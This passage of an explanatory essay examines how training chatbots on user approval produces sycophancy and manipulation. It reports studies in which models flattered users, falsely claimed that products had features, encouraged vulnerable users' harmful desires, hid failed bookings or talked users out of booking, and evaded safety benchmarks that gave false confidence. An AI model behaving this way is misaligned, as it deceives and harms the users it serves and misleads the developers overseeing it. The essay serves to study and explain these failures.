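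Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If so, the signal added in April can't be the whole cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation suggests that thumbs data already played some part in training.

A controlled test at Meta supports the general mechanism. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to approval. The approval signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart users can add to an answer. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned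 real users to the three versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and at the highest weight the chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over when a user's message was unclear. It had learned this from training on approval, because people tend to give hearts to friendly farewells. In the training data, an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart.

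Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain also had the 16% drop in helpfulness. That drop is an estimate from a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding taps changes a chatbot's tone and can make it worse in other ways, but weaker evidence about sycophancy, since the researchers didn't measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes.

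### Approval before the outcome

A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click in some respects. It is deliberate, and users can read the answer before rating it, so an enticing headline isn't enough to get a thumbs-up. Users can also give a thumbs-down, which distinguishes dislike from the lack of a rating. But people usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Someone who asks whether to confront her boss can judge at once whether the answer is clear and encouraging, but not whether the confrontation will go well.

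*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this delay with a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. If the customer bought a product that met her requirement, her benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. For example, if she paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800, her benefit was 0.8. Her benefit was −1 if she bought an unsuitable product and 0 if she bought nothing.

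When the ratings came right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but customers' actual benefit fell so far that, on average, they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

The researchers then simulated what happened after each purchase and showed it to the raters before they gave feedback. This raised both satisfaction and benefit, and an online study with real participants also favoured the models trained this way. The method works because the simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys, not on how the assistant described it, so false promises no longer improve the ratings. But another language model played the customers in training, and most real advice is harder to score than a television's resolution.

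Data from real conversations fit the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In separate data from users who had given feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. The rate was below average when there were signs that users had adopted the chatbot's value judgements or acted on its words. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

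Even the most common type of severe case, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study is also observational, so people who seek this kind of help may simply rate more generously. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the data and the chatbot are Anthropic's.

### A model that learned whom to flatter

Averages can hide what happens to the few people who reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to treat such people differently. (This is a different Williams from the one who studied abandoned searches, but Carroll also led one of the simulations of changing preferences in the previous section.)

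The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated users in four kinds of conversation with it and gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

| Conversation | What tended to earn good feedback | What the model learned |
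| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire | Support for the desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
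| A user's political question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a chatbot can learn to manipulate users without planning far ahead. The recommenders in the simulations of changing preferences, by contrast, gained most from manipulation over a long series of choices.

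At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users open to manipulation, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving the rest appropriate advice.

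A simplified case shows the incentive. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, compared with 2% if it gives everyone harmful encouragement. If it can tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of, it earns approval every time. The company would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might well mistake this for successful personalization.

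The model could distinguish the groups by clues about the user in the conversations, and the result didn't depend on an explicit description of someone as gullible. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

### Safeguards that helped or failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. The tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour, since training on user feedback often had little effect on the scores. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model scored the same as before training.

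Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check each conversation and removed the ones it labeled harmful. They tried a general instruction, a more detailed set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

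In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That is harder to recognize as manipulation, and users may never find out that the tool failed. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but borderline ones got through, and the model still learned from them to give openly harmful answers.

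The users in all these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice about harmful actions unrealistic. The researchers also chose the 2% share themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. They argue that the results matter as long as some real users reward harmful answers, which seems very likely. They also cite a study with human participants in which training on feedback made a model better at misleading the people judging its answers. But nobody knows how often a commercial chatbot, with more safeguards and a mixture of rewards, learns to target people in this way.

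### How chatbots differ from recommenders

The most important difference between a chatbot and a recommendation system is the range of possible outputs. Yahoo's algorithm chose from about 20 stories that editors had selected. Even a video platform with a million items can recommend a clip that supports a particular delusion only if somebody has made one. A chatbot can write a new answer that supports the delusion, using the person's own words and details from earlier conversations. Usually nobody else sees that answer, so nobody else can report it.

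People who respond also have more influence over everyone else. Every visitor produces clicks or skips, but only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot get a heart. Surveys of video viewers also have non-response, but a chatbot developer can't correct for it just by weighting people, because whether they tap depends heavily on the conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on those hearts may use the tone of those conversations when it answers a tax question from someone who has never tapped anything.

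People also often take longer to find out whether a chatbot's answer was good. Viewers generally know by the end of a video whether they enjoyed it, but people may need weeks to learn whether advice about a job or an illness was sound, and some never learn. The difference is one of degree, since a news story can also mislead readers who leave satisfied, and a chatbot's answer to a coding question may fail within seconds.

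Chatbots have the advantage that people often write back to say that a suggestion didn't work or that the chatbot misunderstood them. A developer can learn much more from these replies than from a missing click. Han and colleagues list the tone of a user's next message as another possible signal, but it wouldn't identify people who leave happy with bad advice.

### Return visits and what developers now say

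OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came for. It also said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but described neither in detail. The company still tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

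The HH test shows why return visits aren't enough to judge a version by, although people do return to useful tools. Choosing between versions by how often people come back rewards whatever brings them back, even if it isn't part of any reward signal in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use it more.

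None of this shows that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations, and rewarding approval doesn't necessarily have that effect. HH was too eager to keep people talking, but the models Meta trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to wrap conversations up.

The evidence on whether newer chatbots are less sycophantic is mixed. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But in the feedback data on Claude, exchanges with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people giving feedback had changed.

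Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman had called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. He reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on them. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the earlier gain in daily users as a "'wow' bump". Altman's call doesn't contradict the August statement, because a company could use taps both more carefully and more heavily, but it shows that OpenAI still wanted to use them.

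Some people wanted the agreeable model back. OpenAI reversed one attempt to remove GPT-4o, but later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. They had months to compare the models, so their preference is harder to dismiss than a quick tap, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o gave them better advice.
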